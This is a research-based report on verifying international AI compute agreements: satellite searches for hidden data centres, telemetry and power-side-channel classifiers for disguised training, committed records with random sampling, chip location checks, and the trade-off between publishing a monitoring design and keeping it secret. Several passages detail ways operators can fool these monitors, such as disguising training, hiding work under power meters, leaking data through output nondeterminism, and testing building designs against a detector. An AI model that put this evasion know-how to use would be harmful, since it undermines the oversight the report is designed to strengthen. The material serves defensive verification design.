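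If a program wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary buildings, a search of a million large buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and inspectors would have to look for a handful of real data centres among them. Inspectors could narrow the list with power records if the government being watched supplied those records.

Clymer's result also assumes that nobody is trying to hide computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that, with deliberate concealment, watchers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They do not estimate the probability of finding such a site.

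A more optimistic estimate comes from Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the proposal, says the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and the governments would trace the others through customer records. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, and that both countries control the chip supply and admit each other's auditors.

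The 98.5 per cent is a share of chips, not the chance of finding a particular site. If the governments missed 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips, they would miss about 300,000, enough for three sites of 100,000. The records may also be worse than this assumes, since Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China alone is more than twice that number, if each missing chip counts as one H100. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, because their new owners may have installed them in large data centres that satellites can easily photograph.

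The search would be easier if governments first started tracking every new chip from the factory. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they would then have to find only the chips already hidden when the agreement began. A secret project could still improve its software, but it could not openly replace worn-out chips, and its share of the world's computing power would shrink as the declared data centres grew.

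## Which checks inside a data centre still work when its operator knows how they work?

Random checks of records that the operator can no longer change should hold up best, because an operator who understands the method still doesn't know which records the verifier will pick. Nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind for AI. Monitors that infer a chip's work from its power use or activity exist and are accurate in tests, but some missed a lot of hidden work once the operator had studied them.

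The operator here has declared its site and let a verifier install monitors. It might have promised, for example, to use its chips only to run finished models for users (inference), not to train new ones. It may still cheat if it thinks the risk is low.

### An operator that must not get caught

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper of June 2026, borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to stay hidden. The risk of discovery deters it when

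(chance of detection) × (penalty if caught) > (gain from cheating)

A verifier doesn't need a perfect monitor to deter cheating. If a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 50 if discovered, a detection chance above 20 per cent is enough. A covert adversary has to avoid detection every time, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying until something works. If each day's checks have an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project, the chance of exposing it within 100 days is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent.

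In the model, detection leads to a penalty, which is doubtful when the operator has a plausible excuse, as the Soviet Union did for encrypting missile telemetry. Cankaya raises a similar problem for AI, since a mismatch in the records might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the verifier has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a violation but can prove intent in only 30 per cent of those cases, the chance of doing both is 15 per cent, which would no longer deter the state in the example above.

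### Inferring the work from chip readings

Training leaves a physical trace because it takes more computation than inference. In both, the chip runs data forward through the model, but in training it then works backwards to calculate how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

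Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second they collected nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was above 99 per cent on undisguised work from chip models left out of its training data.

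When the simulated operator knew how the classifier worked, detection fell as low as 6 per cent. After the classifier was retrained, detection was between 43 and 87 per cent on disguises it had not seen. For training spread over several chips, detection was at least 99.6 per cent, which is encouraging because the largest models train on thousands of chips at once. But the largest machine in the study had only eight chips, and the operator in those tests had not seen the classifier's inner workings.

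The method also needs accurate readings. These normally come from software that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before sending them to the verifier. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) instead proposes timing the chip on set tasks. This avoids relying on the chip's firmware, but the tasks still run on the operator's hardware.

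A verifier could also bring its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training. A detector not trained on the disguise being tested caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three cases, but only 48 to 88 per cent in the fourth, depending on the AI model. An extra rule raised the lowest figure to 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Even a disguise that works may therefore delay a competitor by months.

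These classifiers learn to recognise training, so a new disguise may defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including disguised training. But the test used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor. An operator serving many models would have to declare far more kinds of work, and the verifier would need recordings of each.

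Those recordings are the weak point, because if they are faulty, the monitor can miss hidden training without the verifier noticing anything wrong. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and occasionally run known training to test the monitor.

A power meter is even less useful for measuring how much work a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the equation

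energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use. On Nvidia A100 chips, energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the format and values of the numbers, which the operator chooses. Researchers calculated that even if the verifier knows the declared format, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed one because some formats run faster than others. In practice, they managed to hide work equal to 0.41 of the capacity. Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own hardware could cut the calculated limit to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which there is no ready way to measure independently.

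### A hundred false alarms a day

Even an accurate monitor can overwhelm inspectors. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 honest jobs a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms a day

If a monitor raises 100 false alarms a day and the operator adds one hidden training job that it is certain to flag, only one of that day's 101 alarms is real. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of work that was not training. If the same rate held for whole jobs, a data centre running about 10,000 non-training jobs a day would get about 300 false alarms a day.

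Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The chip was also idle for nearly all of those hours, so the rate on a busy chip could be quite different.

A verifier can make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then catch less. The verifier can also apply a second test to each alarm. If the second test is also wrong 1 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the first's, the 100 false alarms fall to one. Two monitors on the same power cable would probably make similar mistakes, so the second test should use different evidence.

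Opinions differ on what classifiers are for. Cankaya thinks a verifier needs evidence of individual pieces of work, because a figure such as the share of computing spent on training shows too little about whether an operator is keeping the rules. A reader commenting on the version posted to LessWrong, *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, replied that a near-term system should rely mainly on classification, because it only has to give early warning. That seems reasonable if the verifier can easily follow up a warning, for instance by checking the flagged job's records.

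### Records the operator cannot rewrite

Cankaya's design fixes the evidence first and examines it later. It has five steps:

1. **Capture.** Network taps copy all the data entering and leaving a group of servers. The operator knows where these taps are, unlike the Soviet navy with its cable in the Sea of Okhotsk.
2. **Commit.** Each tap turns batches of data into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator gets a copy to confirm that nothing else has left the building.
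3. **Declare.** The operator keeps the original data and a list of the work it came from.
4. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility.
5. **Recompute.** Those computers repeat the declared work and compare the result with the record. The operator, the verifier and a third party each provide some of the computers, and all must agree before a verdict leaves the room.

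An operator that cannot produce data that match a hash has failed the check. If the data match but the recomputed result differs, the two sides have to investigate.

Knowing how the checks work does little to help the operator, because it must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will test. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a false record that passes today could still be caught later.

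Training takes too long to repeat in full, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests rerunning short segments from copies of the model that the operator saved during training. It rates the method's feasibility as medium and estimates that development will take one to five years.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related check on the data that leaves the site. The verifier picks an output at random and asks the operator to show that a permitted computation would have predicted it. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry the results of hidden work.

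### Why 300 samples can be enough

If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a billion. To have the same chance when a smaller fraction f is false, the verifier needs roughly 3/f samples, or about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent of records are false.

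The method is therefore better at catching large violations than rare ones. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 1 per cent of the work is the output of 2,000 chips, and if the records of that work were false, 300 samples would probably reveal it. But if only one record in a million is false, the verifier would need about three million samples for the same chance of catching one. This weakness may be acceptable when enforcing a limit on large training runs, but it would be serious if a single forbidden answer, such as instructions for a weapon, could do great harm.

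The calculation also assumes that every check detects a false record. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, the chance of detection with 300 samples falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Checks can also flag honest work. If honest work fails to reproduce 1 per cent of the time, 300 samples will give about three false alarms, and a cheat who is caught could claim to be a false alarm too.

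### What has to hold at the site

Sampling tests only the work that produced records, so the verifier must also account for every chip by taking an inventory and comparing the recorded work with what the chips could have done. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available a day. If the records explain 200,000 of them and the operator says the chips were idle for another 30,000, the verifier still has to ask about the remaining 10,000 chip-hours. Power readings could help check whether the chips were idle, because a busy chip normally draws much more power than an idle one.

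Cankaya only sketches how to do this accounting. It would help to fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for parts of it at short notice. If the data take up all the space, there is no room for a hidden program. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. The machines could not do their normal work during the test.

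The tapped cables must also be the only practical way to get data out. This requires guards, inspections, and shielding or jamming to block radio signals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for the cables that removes hidden signals from the timing and addressing of the traffic. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because simple optical splitters let each side check what the other's equipment sends.

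The remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. Repeating a computation on AI chips can give slightly different results, and a verifier who tolerates small differences leaves room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits for each token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

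At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the site in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. The leak would shrink if the verifier could reproduce the answers exactly. Cankaya thinks this is possible if the operator logs its software, its hardware and how many requests it processed together.

### What exists and what is still a design

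The table draws on Cankaya's working paper and on the gateway design.

| Part | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges already record their traffic with them | Taps that two hostile states would both accept |
| Gateway | A software simulation running at 39 million bits a second | Hardware for links of 100 billion bits a second |
| Exact recomputation | A demonstration on a model with 4 billion parameters | An efficient version for the largest models |
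| Isolated computers | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A version that can rerun AI work |
| Chip accounting | Early experiments with filling memory | A complete, published method |

Monitoring training is harder than monitoring inference. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than they send outside, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its very fast internal links. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes building taps fast enough for this traffic as an open problem, and reports no known published design that commits to the numbers passing between chips during the computation.

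Cankaya and colleagues say that their gateway still needs to be validated in practice and tested by experts trying to defeat it, but they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Cankaya calls the working paper's section on possible attacks "under-developed" and asks specialists to find its mistakes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

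*Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* argues against special verification hardware, such as monitoring chips and processors that attest to their own computations, because it would leave rival states dependent on a few manufacturers. Cankaya proposes that each side use its own equipment and that they compare the results.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. They let an operator prove that it did a computation correctly without showing the data. They are slow. In one test cited in the working paper, a single chip took 803 seconds to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. But checking a sample of computations takes few proofs, and at that speed three chips could produce more than 300 a day. Using these proofs for much larger models, or for training, is still a research problem.

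### Checking where a chip is

Location checks answer a narrower question, whether a chip is still where its owner declared it to be. In the version that relies on delay, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The reply time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The check also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

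Publishing how the delay check works should do little harm. An operator who understands it can delay a reply or refuse to answer, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A smuggler who learns about a tracker hidden in a chip shipment, however, can remove it. The delay check still depends on the key staying inside the chip, and a smuggler who keeps the chip offline loses only the ability to prove where it is. The check is therefore more useful for confirming an honest declaration than for finding a stolen chip.

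Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that states could verify chip location now or soon. But a demonstration on cooperative hardware doesn't show how well the key would survive a determined attack.

The main U.S. proposal to make such checks compulsory, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would make the Commerce Department require location verification on covered chips within 180 days of becoming law. A later draft, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would also accept regular on-site audits or certificates from American companies that control the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion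 article in the Washington Examiner. The bill was still a proposal on 28 June 2026, the date of an amendment that would require the department to consult outside experts and report to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill, but the company sells location checks and would probably gain from it. The Center for AI Safety also supports the bill and criticises Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for saying there was "no evidence" of chip diversion.

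The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. Any feature that accepts messages from outside carries this risk, for honest owners as well as smugglers. On-site audits would avoid it, but inspectors would have to visit every site, and someone could move a chip the day after they left.

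## How much of an AI-compute monitoring system should be public?

The verifier should make most of the system public, including how its monitors work, and keep secret only what it can change quickly, such as which records it will check next. Satellite searches for hidden sites fit this rule less well, because an operator that learns exactly how analysts recognise a data centre can design a building to fool them.

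### The case for publishing

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but a new cipher means new equipment and training for everyone who uses it. Similarly, a verifier can draw new random numbers in a second but might need years to replace the monitors in a data centre.

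Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends designing monitors in the open and paying people who discover flaws. It advises states to assume that any hardware or software has security holes unless experts have scrutinised it intensely for years. A hostile state that finds a hole may exploit it and say nothing. But an operator will want to examine any monitor in its own data centre anyway, so hiding the design from everyone else would mainly stop people who might report flaws from finding them.

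A rival state also has good reason to refuse a monitor it cannot inspect, because the verifier could use a secret test to spy. For example, the verifier could check whether the state's AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which might reveal a weakness in the state's military.

Openness also helps deterrence, because an operator decides whether to cheat based on how likely it thinks detection is, and it may be wrong. Suppose an operator would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 50 if caught. If the monitors would catch 60 per cent of violations but the operator believes they would catch 10 per cent, it expects to lose only 5 units and cheats. If it knew the true figure, it would expect to lose 30 and would not cheat.

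### What loses value once the operator knows it

A legal limit has to be public so that companies can obey it, but they will then design products to fit just within it. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Nvidia built new chips for the Chinese market that fit the limits. A monitor's alarm threshold can stay secret, which helps because an operator that knows the alarm sounds at 5 megawatts of unexplained power can keep its hidden work at 4.9.

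Tests of AI models lose value if an operator sees the questions in advance, because it can train its model to pass them. A reserve method, such as an informer or an undisclosed sensor, works only while the operator doesn't know to avoid it. A state that uses a secret method to accuse another of cheating must also either reveal the method or ask others to trust its word.

Some signs of computing are fairly easy to alter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to evade five kinds of outside monitoring. An operator could put a data centre inside a power plant, pump its heat into a large body of water, buy through shell companies, employ few people or use older chips. Any competent government could think of these, so publishing the list reveals little. An operator would gain much more from learning which disguises work against a particular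 verifier.

### Sampled records and satellite images

Sampling works very well when the method is public but the choice of records to check is secret. If 1 per cent of an operator's records are false, 300 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, even if the operator knows the formula, the software and the number of samples. If a spy told the operator in advance which records would make up half of the sample, it could make sure those were genuine, and the chance would fall to 78 per cent. Cankaya's design avoids this risk because the verifier draws the sample only after the operator has committed to its records.

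The operator may in turn suspect the verifier of choosing records in order to spy. The standard cryptographic remedy is for each side to pick a random number and give the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which records to check. Neither side can steer the result if the other chose honestly. A side that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a failed check.

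Satellite images are a harder case. Suppose a verifier searches them with a program that recognises data centres, and each disguised design has an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling it. An operator without the program has to build a design untested, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the program will recognise it. An operator with a copy can test designs in simulation before building one. If it tests 30, the chance that at least one fools the program is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent.

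The verifier can therefore publish the general signs it looks for, but should keep the program secret. It should also replace the program regularly, because a spy could still copy it. The operator cannot easily redesign a finished building, so each new version of the program has another chance to recognise it. If each version has an independent 30 per cent chance, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five will recognise the building. The true figure would probably be lower, because new versions tend to repeat some of the old ones' mistakes.

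### President Carter's admission

The United States faced a similar choice over its camera satellites. President Kennedy kept them secret because he feared that the Soviet Union, which had shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960, would interfere with them too. According to Richelson, some of Kennedy's advisers objected that secrecy would make it easier to portray the programme as illicit. Soviet protests faded once the country had its own reconnaissance satellites.

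By 1978 US reconnaissance satellites were an open secret. In *Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives*, Blake (1978) commented for the CIA on a White House paper about admitting to them. According to the White House paper, President Johnson had mentioned the satellites in a speech in the mid-1960s, and President Carter had done so on a radio call-in programme in March 1977. Yet when officials defended an arms treaty, they could officially speak only of "national technical means", a phrase that meant little to many voters. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had proposed admitting to the satellites to make the government's assurances more credible, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, rejected the proposal.

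Some agencies feared that admitting the satellites existed would bring irresistible demands for their pictures, which could lead adversaries to hide more. Blake worried that former staff would take the admission as permission to discuss details. He also thought that an admission that didn't show what the satellites could do would be "an empty shell which will not convert any Doubting Thomases".

On 21 September 1978, Carter approved admitting that the United States used satellites for photographic reconnaissance, and he announced it in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October. American diplomats told the Soviet Union and allied governments in the days before the speech. The admission was narrow, and the National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) told staff that no other security rule had changed and that the office's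 own existence was still secret.

Six weeks after the speech, the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978) noted no adverse reactions at home or abroad. A Soviet diplomat remarked only that other countries might be sensitive about it. Congressional offices saw the announcement as fairly unimportant. But the American public still doubted that the government could verify SALT II, as Blake had predicted.

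The CIA memo covers political reactions, not whether Soviet crews hid more from the satellites. If they did, the KH-11 manual that Moscow had bought that spring is a likelier cause than the admission. The episode shows that a government can admit to a widely known method without a diplomatic crisis, and that a bare admission may reassure few people. A verifier that announced it had excellent AI monitors but let nobody test them would probably get a similar response.

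### Monitoring that exposes the monitored side

Publishing how a monitor works doesn't require publishing what it collects. States may fear the collection more than the disclosure of the method, according to Coe and Vaynman (2019). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side attack or win an arms race.

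In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, an agreement can deter the first state from arming secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, and the state loses it if it is caught or its new weapons appear. G is the state's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. In an invented example with λ = 0.2, S = 5, G = 20 and k = 1, the condition becomes 1 + 4τ ≥ 3, so the watcher must detect at least half of the efforts that have not yet succeeded.

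Suppose that inspections that detect more than 40 per cent would also reveal enough to make an attack attractive. No agreement could then satisfy both states. If better-designed inspections raised that limit to 70 per cent, any detection level between 50 and 70 per cent would satisfy both.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him personally, so inspecting it would have shown the United States how to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, which supports the explanation that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect him.

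The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s had a better outcome. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The trade-off may not be the main reason agreements are rare. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and Vaynman argues in a later book that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible.

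AI monitoring may face a milder trade-off than missile inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that an inspector learns little that is sensitive by walking past AI chips, unless they are next to a weapons laboratory, so it advises states to keep the two apart. Like the missile sensor, the hashes and isolated computers in Cankaya's design should yield a verdict without releasing the operator's data.

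Military data centres are harder to monitor, because even their locations are sensitive. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests keeping chips in monitored containers that the other side cannot locate. A state could also commit to a hidden list of its sites and reveal the entries gradually, or exempt a few sites at first. None of this fully solves the camouflage problem, in which the operator wants to see a test before running it but the verifier wants to keep it secret. Neutral experts could examine the test, but both states would have to trust them.

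### A rule against deliberate concealment

An AI agreement could forbid operators to hide their computing. To avoid SALT's disputes over whether concealment had impeded verification, it could list forbidden acts, whether or not they succeed:

- running more than an agreed number of chips at an undeclared site
- falsifying power or purchase records
- jamming satellites or tampering with monitors
- adding computations to make training look like other work
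- swamping the verifier with needlessly complicated declarations

The last of these comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, which cites START's rule on missile telemetry as a model. It also suggests that agreements should legalise some kinds of monitoring, as the Open Skies Treaty did for unarmed reconnaissance flights.

A rule based on declarations makes some breaches easy to recognise. If inspectors find 5,000 chips at a site missing from the operator's list, they don't have to prove intent or reveal which satellite led them there. Someone still has to find the site, and the agreement would have to penalise operators that refuse visits. Disguised training is harder to judge because dummy computations can have a legitimate purpose. Operators of large training clusters sometimes run them to keep power use steady, since sudden swings can disturb the grid. The agreement could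 require operators to declare this work so that the verifier could check it.

Ordinary commercial secrecy could also look like concealment. Developers buy land through shell companies, ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements and keep their customers' names private. A ban on anything that hinders observation would cover all of this. A narrower rule could let companies keep secrets from the public and their competitors as long as they confidentially declared each site, its owner and its chips to the verifier. The verifier would then hold a list that spies and saboteurs would want.

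### Testing monitors and replacing them

Recent proposals mostly favour open designs and adversarial testing. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a whole monitoring system. In 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* also proposed paying people to find flaws and keeping test content secret. In 2026, Cankaya published a design and asked specialists to attack it. People paid to find flaws may try less hard than a state with a secret project, so the best testers would probably be funded government teams with several months to prepare.

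When one monitor becomes less effective, an overlapping one can still deter evasion. If an operator has a 20 per cent chance of evading one monitor and a 5 per cent chance of evading another, and the two are independent, its chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. If it learns to defeat the first completely, its chance rises to 5 per cent, which may still be low enough to deter it while the verifier finds a replacement.

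Secret tests lose their value fastest, because some can be used only once. A verifier that shows operators ten single-use tests a month needs 120 new ones a year. An agreement could reduce that need by letting the verifier apply future tests to work the operator has already committed to, so that the operator would have to disguise its work well enough to pass tests nobody has written yet.
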